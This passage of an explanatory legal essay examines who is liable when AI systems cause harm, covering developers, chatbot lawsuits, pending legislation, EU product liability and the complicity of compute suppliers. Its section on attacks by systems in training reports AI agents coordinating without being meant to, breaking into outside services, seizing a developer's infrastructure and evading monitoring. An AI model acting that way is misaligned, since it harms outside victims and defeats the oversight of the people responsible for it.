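In theory a court could treat waiting as one more precaution. Suppose a year's delay would have halved the remaining 1 in 1,000 risk, avoiding $10 million of expected loss. The model is worth $1 billion to the people of S, and if we value benefits 5% less for each year people wait for them, the delay would have cost about $50 million. That is more than the loss avoided, so F wasn't negligent to go ahead. If the attack could have done $200 billion of damage, waiting would have avoided $100 million of expected loss, and F would have been negligent under the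 Hand formula. But if Weil is right about how courts behave, they wouldn't do this calculation, and F would win in both cases.

Under strict liability, F would owe compensation in both cases if a court accepted that its model had caused the loss. But F would still have been free to decide whether to wait, and it might still have chosen not to. With $20 billion at stake, a year's delay would have saved F at most $10 million in expected damages, and it might have lost more than that in sales.

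Products liability would probably treat F much as negligence does. The victims would need to describe a safer design that was available when F released the model, and releasing the same model a year later would not count as a safer design. F's timing would not matter under vicarious liability, which would depend on whether the model itself had done wrong and whether F counted as its employer. Hilbert's scheme treats F's decision to build the model as the founding choice, so a court applying it would ask how foreseeable this kind of attack was when F made that decision. F would therefore have a better defence if it had trained the model in 2022 than in 2026.

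Early growth can also do harm through other companies. If F's model led a careless rival to rush, and a criminal used the rival's model, F may have contributed a good deal to the danger. The victims would have a claim against the rival but almost no chance of recovering anything from F, since competing with another company isn't a tort and the rival made its own decision to be careless.

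## What have courts, regulators and legislatures done so far?

Courts have decided very little about who pays when an AI system does harm. In McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, legal experts say liability is clear in some cases but that courts haven't fully tested how existing law applies to AI, especially when someone must prove what a company knew or intended. Most of the lawsuits concern chatbots that companies had already released. The attacks of 2026, by systems still in training or under test, have led some officials to ask whether the law can apply to developers before they release a system.

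### Harm to a chatbot's own users

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with one of the company's chatbots, and she alleged that the company had designed its app to make children emotionally dependent on it. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology.

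In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so she made no finding that the chatbot caused the death. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She declined to rule at that point that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment. She also allowed the claims against Google to proceed, on the theories that it had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly helped the company distribute it.

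The parties settled in January 2026, as did several other families with similar claims, and they didn't publish the terms. So no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing into about a week to release the model before a competing Google product. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that it had caused the death. It said Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

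The claim about testing is the most relevant to firm F because it concerns a decision made before Adam used the model. The Raines also relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a company to stop an unlawful or unfair practice but doesn't provide damages. They asked for age checks, parental controls and independent audits. Such an order would change how OpenAI offers its product but wouldn't limit which models it could train.

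### The Florida State University shooting

Sewell and Adam used the products their parents blamed, but the victims of the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 were strangers to OpenAI, like the victims in the invented case. Two people died and six more were shot. Prosecutors later reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman.

Several victims and relatives have sued OpenAI in federal court. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, according to Capriel (2026), in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, and another plaintiff alleges that it encouraged him. A survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, as Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, reports. OpenAI denies responsibility for the crime and has raised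 several defences:

- **It couldn't have known.** Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it had no way to know what the gunman planned, and no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.
- **Someone else committed the crime.** OpenAI says it isn't liable when a criminal makes use of factual information.
- **ChatGPT isn't a product.** If the court agrees, the claims that it was defective will fail. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports both this argument and the one about factual information.
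- **Free speech.** The widow has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct.

The defence about factual information seems strong if ChatGPT only gave the gunman information he could have found in an encyclopedia. It is much weaker if the chatbot encouraged him, since encouragement isn't information. Judge Conway's ruling counts against the third defence, though she was considering what an app did to a child who used it.

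The first defence depends partly on what OpenAI could see. American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from somebody else's crime. But in 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens to kill someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. It is unsettled whether a chatbot company is comparable to a therapist, though the comparison looks closest when the company has noticed a threat. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* mentions a report that in 2025 OpenAI flagged the account of the person later accused of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but didn't tell the police. OpenAI later agreed to change how it works with Canadian law enforcement.

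*OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that by late November the plaintiffs had amended their complaints and OpenAI had again asked the court to dismiss them. If the judge dismisses the suits because the gunman chose to commit the crime, F would have a useful precedent in Florida. But the judge could instead dismiss them on a narrower ground, for example that OpenAI knew nothing about this particular user, and that would not help F.

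### Attacks by systems in training

In 2026 AI systems began harming outsiders without any criminal telling them to. The most detailed public account of OpenAI's incidents comes from a motion that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed against the company in September. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) describes the motion, whose allegations no court has tested.

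According to the motion, groups of OpenAI's agents began communicating with each other during training in May, in ways the company hadn't intended. OpenAI noticed only weeks later, when the activity crashed an internal system. It fixed the specific weakness involved and launched a new group of agents on 8 July. More than 500 of these agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the incident for OpenAI, put the number at about 700. Hugging Face's staff watched the attack but couldn't stop it, even by destroying some of their own systems. The attack ended on 12 July and, according to the motion, nobody knows why. Another group of agents later took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

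The motion describes two earlier attacks that took much longer to come to light. In May, OpenAI's agents disrupted RubyGems, a service for software developers, while doing routine business tasks. In June, an agent gained access to an Australian government website. WPTV says the site contained private healthcare information. But *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) calls it the Medicare statistics portal, which suggests that at least some of its data was less sensitive than patients' records.

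| Target | Attack | When OpenAI knew | When others learned of OpenAI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | May | Months later | 11 September, when researchers revealed it |
| Australian portal | June | August | 10 September (the government), 23 September (the public) |
| Hugging Face | July | 20 July | 21 July |

OpenAI reported the breach to the Australian government through a routine inbox for security problems, without alerting senior officials. Australia's prime minister called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable. OpenAI can be criticised for taking more than a month, and perhaps nearly three, to discover the breach, and then for waiting at least ten days before telling the victim.

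By 25 September OpenAI had disclosed several dozen other incidents, including attempts to get into the websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In another incident, agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests since April. According to reports in late September, the two companies were investigating tens of thousands of cases, though that total seems to include minor evasions of monitoring as well as attacks on outsiders.

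If Florida's account of what happened in May is right, OpenAI had better reason to expect trouble in July than most developers have, because its own systems had just misbehaved in a similar way. A court in a negligence case would have to ask whether it was reasonable to fix one weakness and start again. It might consider how burdensome a longer pause would have been and how dangerous the next group of agents looked at the time.

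Hugging Face would probably do better suing for negligence than suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. That act lets victims sue, but it mostly covers people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and it expressly rules out claims for negligently designed software. McCabe reports that the attacks happened without the developers' knowledge. Existing law, which deals quite well with people who use AI systems to hack, therefore deals less well with companies whose AI systems hack without their knowledge.

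OpenAI also restricted its own work. On 25 September it said that training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models remained paused after a further incident. This was its second pause in less than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but OpenAI itself would decide when it had met that condition.

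### Florida asks a court to stop development

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's Office relied on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on common law. Tom's Hardware lists claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026: *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

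On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. Most of his requests concern ChatGPT in Florida. He wants OpenAI to stop offering it to minors, stop calling it safe, and prevent it from claiming human feelings or prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. But he also wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party.

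That last request bears more directly on responsibility for permitting AI development than anything else in these cases. Garcia, the Raines and the victims of the shooting seek remedies for harm that has already happened. Florida wants to stop OpenAI from creating a model without outside approval, whether or not the model would ever hurt anyone. If the court made the order, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether a training run was safe enough. If the court refused because no statute gives it that power, Florida's legislature would know what it had to change and would find it harder to excuse doing nothing.

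The legal basis for such an order looks thin. Uthmeier argues that because the trade practices act expressly authorises injunctions, he needs to show only that the state is likely to win, not that waiting would cause irreparable harm. If he is right, and the state can show that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT's safety, a court could readily order the company to stop misleading them. Misleading parents is a much weaker basis for an order to stop training new models, because OpenAI could train a model without saying anything to anyone in Florida. The negligence and nuisance claims fit the request better, but his argument for the more lenient test depends on the trade practices act.

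An injunction also might not reach OpenAI in California, where the company is based. The act says that an injunction is effective throughout Florida, and Tom's Hardware doubts that the motion would have force outside the state. A court can sometimes order a company within its jurisdiction to do something elsewhere, but supervising research across the country would be a large step for a county-level Florida court.

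Uthmeier relies heavily on statements by OpenAI's own people. According to the motion, OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that companies shouldn't train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people will keep control of the models. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term and that OpenAI wasn't on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

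This is good evidence that OpenAI foresaw the danger. But Altman and his colleagues were calling for rules that would bind everyone, and OpenAI responded to the motion by saying it supports policies for the entire industry, not for one company, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. If OpenAI stopped and its competitors didn't, the order might do little to make Floridians safer. Using the warnings in court may also discourage companies from voicing their fears, though it would be worse if a company could escape blame for a danger by announcing it and carrying on.

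Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, reported Uthmeier's request on the day he filed it. A later Hindustan Times article on the state's campaign against technology companies, *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, says Uthmeier has asked for the order but mentions no decision.

### Other investigations

Florida's attorney general also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 because of the university shooting. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* lists documents it requested, including charts of the company's management on three dates, the last being the day of the attack. Investigators may want to know which managers were responsible for what. The problem of many hands makes that difficult to determine. In September, Uthmeier called for new criminal penalties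 for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, which may mean he doubts that existing law is enough.

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in October under its consumer protection law. The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting its products and releasing ChatGPT carelessly as it tried to win the AI race. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* says the state wants financial penalties and an injunction. Penalties go to the state, so people hurt by ChatGPT might receive nothing even if Texas wins completely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Democrats won the office of Texas attorney general in November. Paxton's successor could therefore drop the case or widen it.

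An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. The words "likely to cause" allow the FTC to act on a risk before anyone is hurt, whereas a negligence claimant must show actual damage.

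The test is better suited to a chatbot that harms its customers than to an agent that attacks another company. Hugging Face is a business, and it wasn't buying anything from the agents. The FTC could perhaps argue that such attacks also injure the people whose data the attacked companies hold. Even if it wins, it usually gets an order about future conduct, because the Supreme Court in 2021 cut back its power to recover money for victims.

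### Laws about compensation and laws about reporting

Legislatures have mostly required developers to report dangers to the government. Few of the new laws specify who must pay for the resulting harm, and some of the bills would have opposite effects.

| Measure | Position | New right to compensation? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | No | Removes one defence |
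| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Safety plans and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | Safety plans and incident reports |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Proposed | Yes | Treats AI systems as products |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal) | Proposed | No | Shutdown orders and penalties |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Yes | Strict liability for defects |

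AB 316 is the Californian law closest to the question of later agents. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. If F's model launched the attack by itself, F couldn't defend itself in a Californian court by blaming the model. But F could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, that F's own conduct didn't cause the loss, or that someone else was at fault. The victims would still have to prove negligence or find another basis for their claim.

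California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. California generally allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident, and New York will allow 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also covers frontier developers' safety practices, including outside audits, but not payments to victims.

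A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't limit how long discovery takes. In the Australian case, OpenAI did not learn of a June breach until August, so the deadline would not have started until then. Reporting also depends on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, but it excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke that deception and requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. An attack that caused large financial losses but injured nobody might therefore not be reportable.

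The fines are also small for companies of this size, at most $1 million for a breach of SB 53. F would save $60 million by omitting the precaution described earlier, which SB 53 wouldn't necessarily require. The law may do more good through lawsuits, since it requires F to publish safety promises that victims can use as evidence if F breaks them.

Some proposals would have offered developers legal protection in return for outside scrutiny. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some claims for personal injury and property damage. This could persuade F to have its model examined, but people harmed by the model would then depend on the quality of a certifier that F chose and paid. A certifier that failed dangerous models might lose customers to one that passed them.

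The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would do more for victims. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide and let injured people sue developers over unsafe designs and missing warnings. That would remove OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT isn't a product. The bill would help less with an attack during training, before there is a product to use.

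The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Two congressmen introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, but OpenAI hadn't released the model used in the attack. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack began inside a test. F would be exempt too, because the bill applies only if training cost more than $100 million and F spent exactly that.

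### Could Congress override the states?

A federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. Technology companies have wanted this for AI because they would rather follow one set of rules than 50. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

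Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so AB 316 and the other state AI laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

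A draft bill in June 2026 would have pre-empted state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, it would grow 512-fold in three years. Pre-emption might be reasonable if a strong federal law replaced the state rules. Without one, it would amount to permitting three more years of development on the companies' own terms.

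The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. That wording seems not to affect ordinary negligence claims, though F would no doubt argue that a jury's verdict can impose a duty as effectively as a statute. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one, but she hadn't published the revised text by the end of the month.

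A separate proposal, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make when using the developers' systems, if the developers published certain information about those systems. It wouldn't have protected F from lawsuits by a criminal's victims.

As of 2 December, there was no comprehensive federal AI law. The Congress elected in 2024 ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress. Lau and colleagues describe calls for mandatory incident reports, a power to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and rules on AI liability. A total federal shield for developers therefore looks unlikely soon, but Trump could veto a strict law.

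### Europe's liability law and its time limits

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain harm caused by defects. To help claimants prove their case, a court can order a company to disclose documents, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If a defect and a crime together cause the harm, the criminal's role doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

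The directive would cover little of the loss to F's victims, despite these favourable rules. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use exclusively for work. A manufacturer couldn't recover the price of its machinery, and nobody could recover purely financial losses. If the $20 billion consisted of industrial equipment, stolen money and lost business, the victims might recover nothing under the directive and would have to rely on national negligence law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so F's liability for an open-weight model could depend on whether it published the weights as part of its business.

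A claimant has three years to sue from the date she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her right normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Suppose F releases its model in January 2027 and the attack happens in January 2029. A person who discovers F's role in June 2029 has until June 2032 to sue. If she discovers it only in 2036, she has until January 2037, when the ten years end. Substantially modifying the model starts a new ten-year period for claims against whoever is responsible for the modified version.

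American time limits vary by state and are often shorter. Florida allows two years for most negligence claims, so the victims of the university shooting generally have until April 2027 to sue. But the period normally runs from the injury, not from the decision to train the model, so a developer can face a claim over a decision it made many years earlier. By then, most of the people involved may have left and few records may remain.

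Under the directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew, so F couldn't use this defence merely because it had skipped a test that others knew how to run. This gives F less reason to stay ignorant than negligence law does. Member states may exclude the defence for some kinds of product.

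The defence would be hard to use for hacking ability in a model released in 2027, after years of warnings and the attacks of 2026. It would be stronger for an ability that no existing test could detect. If F keeps control of the model and can still update it, F must also take account of what becomes discoverable after release. If F publishes the weights and can no longer update them, its control probably ends on publication. F could then benefit, at least under this rule, from having released the model in a way that left F unable to act on later discoveries.

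## Are chip makers and cloud providers responsible for how dual-use compute is used?

Once chip maker C has delivered its chips, it can't easily take them back, much like a developer that has published its weights. But data-centre company P still owns the machines that firm F rents, and could switch them off during a training run. Neither company chose what F would train. If state S had wanted to stop F, though, it would probably have started with C and P, because hardware is easier to control than anything else that goes into a frontier model.

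### Why compute is easier to control than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs are detectable, because they often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Compute is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, whereas datasets and algorithms can be copied and shared repeatedly. Compute is also quantifiable, since a company's computing power is easy to measure and report. Finally, a small number of companies dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the production of the machines that print the finest circuits.

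A government can use these properties to find out who is training large models, direct compute towards work it favours, and cut off companies that break its rules. They also weaken the usual excuses of ignorance and lack of control, because compute is detectable and only a few firms sell it.

This kind of control doesn't last, though. Pilz and colleagues say that oversight of the largest users helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". They report that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute to train in 2020, and that two years later Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. If P had checked every customer who spent at least $4 million on a training run, it would have caught GPT-3 but missed Mosaic's model. And a criminal who copies F's weights needs only enough compute to run the model, which is so little that P would hardly notice the order.

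### What C and P can see

Watching dual-use chips run reveals little about what they are being used for, because they multiply large tables of numbers whatever the task. F's model probably learned to hack partly by learning to program, so even F couldn't have identified which hours of computing made the model dangerous.

A chip maker learns the customer's name and the size of the order, or only the distributor's name if it sells through one. After delivery, it can refuse software updates and further orders, but the chips keep working. A cloud provider can see how many machines a developer is using, for how long and how heavily. That may be enough to tell that the developer is training a very large model, but not whether the model can hack. Contracts and encryption often prevent the provider from looking further.

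On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, the cloud provider's contribution counts for more than the chip maker's. The chip maker contributed once and couldn't undo it, while the cloud provider contributed every day of the training run and could have stopped at any point. The provider is therefore more to blame if it learned something alarming partway through.

Engineers might eventually reduce this difference. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that a regulator could restrict remotely, physical limits on how many chips can work together, and training runs that need several parties' approval. Some of these ideas still need basic research. If C could disable its chips after selling them, it would have something like P's power and more of P's responsibility. But C has good reasons not to want that power, because C, or anyone who stole its access codes, could also disable chips that a hospital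 depends on.

### Helping a crime through ordinary trade

F's victims could accuse C and P of aiding and abetting, which roughly means knowingly helping someone commit a wrong. Four US Supreme Court decisions since 2023 have made such claims very difficult to win against companies that sell the same thing to everyone.

The first case arose after a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS murdered 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an American antiterrorism law because ISIS had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court set out three requirements for liability. The person who received the help must have committed a wrong, the defendant must have been generally aware of playing a part in something unlawful, and the defendant must have knowingly given substantial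 help with the wrong itself.

The family had met the first two requirements but not the third. To decide whether help is substantial, courts consider the nature of the wrong, the amount and duration of the help, and the defendant's presence, state of mind and relationship with the wrongdoer. Knowledge and help can partly make up for each other, so a company that helped very little is liable only if it had a guiltier state of mind. The platforms had treated ISIS much like their billions of other users, and the family didn't claim that the gunman had used them to plan the attack. The family also couldn't identify any duty to cut off customers who misused the service.

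Two years later, Mexico lost a lawsuit that accused seven American gun makers of supplying dealers they knew were selling to drug cartels. Justice Elena Kagan wrote, in an opinion excerpted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), that an ordinary merchant isn't liable for customers' crimes merely because he knows some of them will misuse his goods. To be liable, he must do something to promote the crime. The gun makers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico hadn't named the dealers it meant.

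Kagan contrasted the gun makers with a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court upheld in 1943. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the authorities had warned it that criminal doctors were buying from it.

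In March 2026 the Court went further in a copyright case, unanimously reversing a $1 billion verdict that music companies had won against Cox. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving subscribers after being told repeatedly that they were downloading music illegally. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable only if it intended the infringement, which a claimant can prove only by showing that the provider encouraged it or tailored the service to it. Knowing that a particular customer will infringe isn't enough. Two justices agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out other theories of liability, including ordinary aiding and abetting. The law professors Cotropia and Gibson complain in *Getting Online Copyright Right* that the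 opinion "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'", but they think the decision is good on balance.

A court considering a cyberattack wouldn't have to follow a copyright case, but P's lawyers would cite it because Cox also provided a continuing service, received warnings about particular customers and could have disconnected them.

The accusations against the technology company Cisco were much worse. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement said it had helped the Chinese government build a surveillance system to find them, and that officials then tortured them. According to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), they alleged that Cisco's executives voiced support for the campaign against Falun Gong to Chinese leaders, that the company advertised its services in brochures as useful for that campaign, and that its engineers designed tools to identify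 believers. If all this is true, Cisco is far more like the pharmacy than like Twitter.

On 23 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that courts can't create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue over certain violations of international law. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act doesn't cover people who merely aid torture. The Court didn't consider whether the allegation was true. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* describes the decision as largely barring suits against companies for aiding human rights abuses.

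| Decision | Knowledge | Intent | Assistance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Taamneh* | Knowing that wrongdoers use the service isn't enough | Conscious, culpable participation | Substantial help with the attack itself | Claim failed |
| *Smith & Wesson* | Knowing that some buyers will commit crimes isn't enough | Wanting the crime to succeed | More than ordinary sales | Claim failed |
| *Cox* | Knowing that a particular customer infringes isn't enough | Intending the infringement | Encouragement or a tailored service | $1 billion verdict reversed |
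| *Cisco* | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided | No right to sue |

*Cisco* wouldn't prevent F's victims from suing C and P under U.S. state tort law. The ruling would matter if a foreign government used C's chips to track down and torture dissidents, because the dissidents would have lost their main route into U.S. federal court, even if they had a letter proving that C knew about this use.

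### Western chips in Russian weapons

None of the four decisions settles whether a supplier can be liable for ordinary negligence. Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting because a federal statute protects gun makers from most other claims over criminals' use of their guns, including negligence claims, but no such statute protects chip makers.

In December 2025 Ukrainian civilians filed several negligence suits in a state court in Dallas against Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics. They or their relatives were in places that Russia attacked with missiles and drones. The plaintiffs say these weapons contained the companies' components, and that the companies ignored repeated warnings that intermediaries were sending the parts to Russia. The chip makers had previously said that they stopped selling to Russia after the 2022 invasion and didn't want their products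 used in weapons. No jury has tested the allegations.

The companies can make some of the gun makers' arguments. Many of the parts are cheap and common, and may have passed through several traders before reaching a weapons factory. But the claimants have two advantages that F's victims would lack. The components were inside the weapons, whereas C's chips helped to make a model that somebody else later used. And C's sale to F was legal, but sanctions prohibited supplying Russia with these parts, so a breach would be strong evidence of negligence.

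If the Ukrainians won, C would therefore have to watch for illegal diversion of its chips, but it wouldn't necessarily have to investigate a lawful customer's safety practices.

### Three things that P might have known

P's best legal argument is that it helped F, not the criminal. The criminal may not yet have planned any attack when F trained the model, so P could hardly have knowingly helped him with it. The strength of the moral case against P depends on what P knew.

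Suppose first that P knows only that F has rented many machines. P isn't liable for aiding and abetting, and a negligence claim would almost certainly fail, because P had no more reason to suspect F than any other large customer, such as a weather service. P also isn't to blame, unless it should have known more.

Suppose P has read public warnings that large training runs may produce models capable of serious cyberattacks. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* protect a company that knows only that some customers will do harm. A court would probably reject a negligence claim too, as American courts have refused to make car dealers check their customers' licences.

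Moral blame can begin here, because P could do something useful at little cost. Suppose asking F how it will test the model and reading the answers would take $100,000 of staff time. The attack has an expected cost of $100 million, so asking is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading F to prevent the attack. If P doesn't ask, it deserves some criticism, though much less than F. But P shouldn't refuse to serve F over a general warning, since the model will probably be harmless and is worth $1 billion to the public.

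Finally, suppose F has finished training and is using P's machines to prepare the model for release. An engineer at F sends P test results showing that the model is very good at hacking, and says F will publish the weights next week anyway. As before, a finished model that can hack raises the expected cost of the attack to $2 billion.

Even then, a claim for aiding and abetting would probably fail. P doesn't want anyone to commit a crime, and under the reasoning in *Cox* it wouldn't matter that the warning concerned a particular customer. The claim would be stronger if P offered F a discount to finish before anyone could investigate, because that would make P look a little more like the pharmacy.

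Negligence is the more promising claim. In 1975 a California court held that a landlord who knew a tenant's dog was dangerous, and who had the power to end the tenancy, could be liable when the dog attacked a visiting child. P also knows of a danger on its property and can end the rental. The comparison is imperfect because evicting the tenant removes the dog from the property, while F may already have a copy of the weights elsewhere. Courts might also refuse to extend the duty to stolen money and lost business, but P would at least have a case to answer.

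P's moral position is much worse than its legal one. It has specific evidence, it can suspend F's account within minutes, and a few days' delay would give it time to check that evidence. If it does nothing because F is a valuable customer, it is seriously to blame, whether or not a court would make it pay damages. If the engineer had written to C instead, C could have alerted the authorities and refused F's next order, but it couldn't have stopped the release.

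The law has good reasons to leave some gap between blame and liability. The Court feared in *Taamneh* that a looser rule would make every communications company liable for crimes that it knew about and failed to stop. This objection seems weaker against a rule about frontier training. Facebook has billions of users and can't know them all, but very few customers can spend $100 million on one training run. P probably negotiated F's contract individually and assigned engineers to the account (some cloud companies also own shares in the developers they supply). The Court described the platforms' relationship with ISIS as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", which would be an odd description of P's relationship with F.

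### What suppliers must do now

The strictest duties on suppliers concern foreign buyers. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. They also may not sell controlled chips to a buyer elsewhere who they know will pass them on illegally. Under the export regulations, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness from a seller's deliberate refusal to look. A chip maker can therefore break export law in a state of mind that might not make it an accomplice under *Smith & Wesson*.

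American policy on chip sales to China has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. By August it had agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. Under a January 2026 rule, officials were to review each application for such sales instead of presuming they would refuse it. The rule also required independent testing of the chips and checks on the buyers, and it kept the ban on Nvidia's best chips. Meanwhile, Chinese officials pressed companies to buy Chinese chips.

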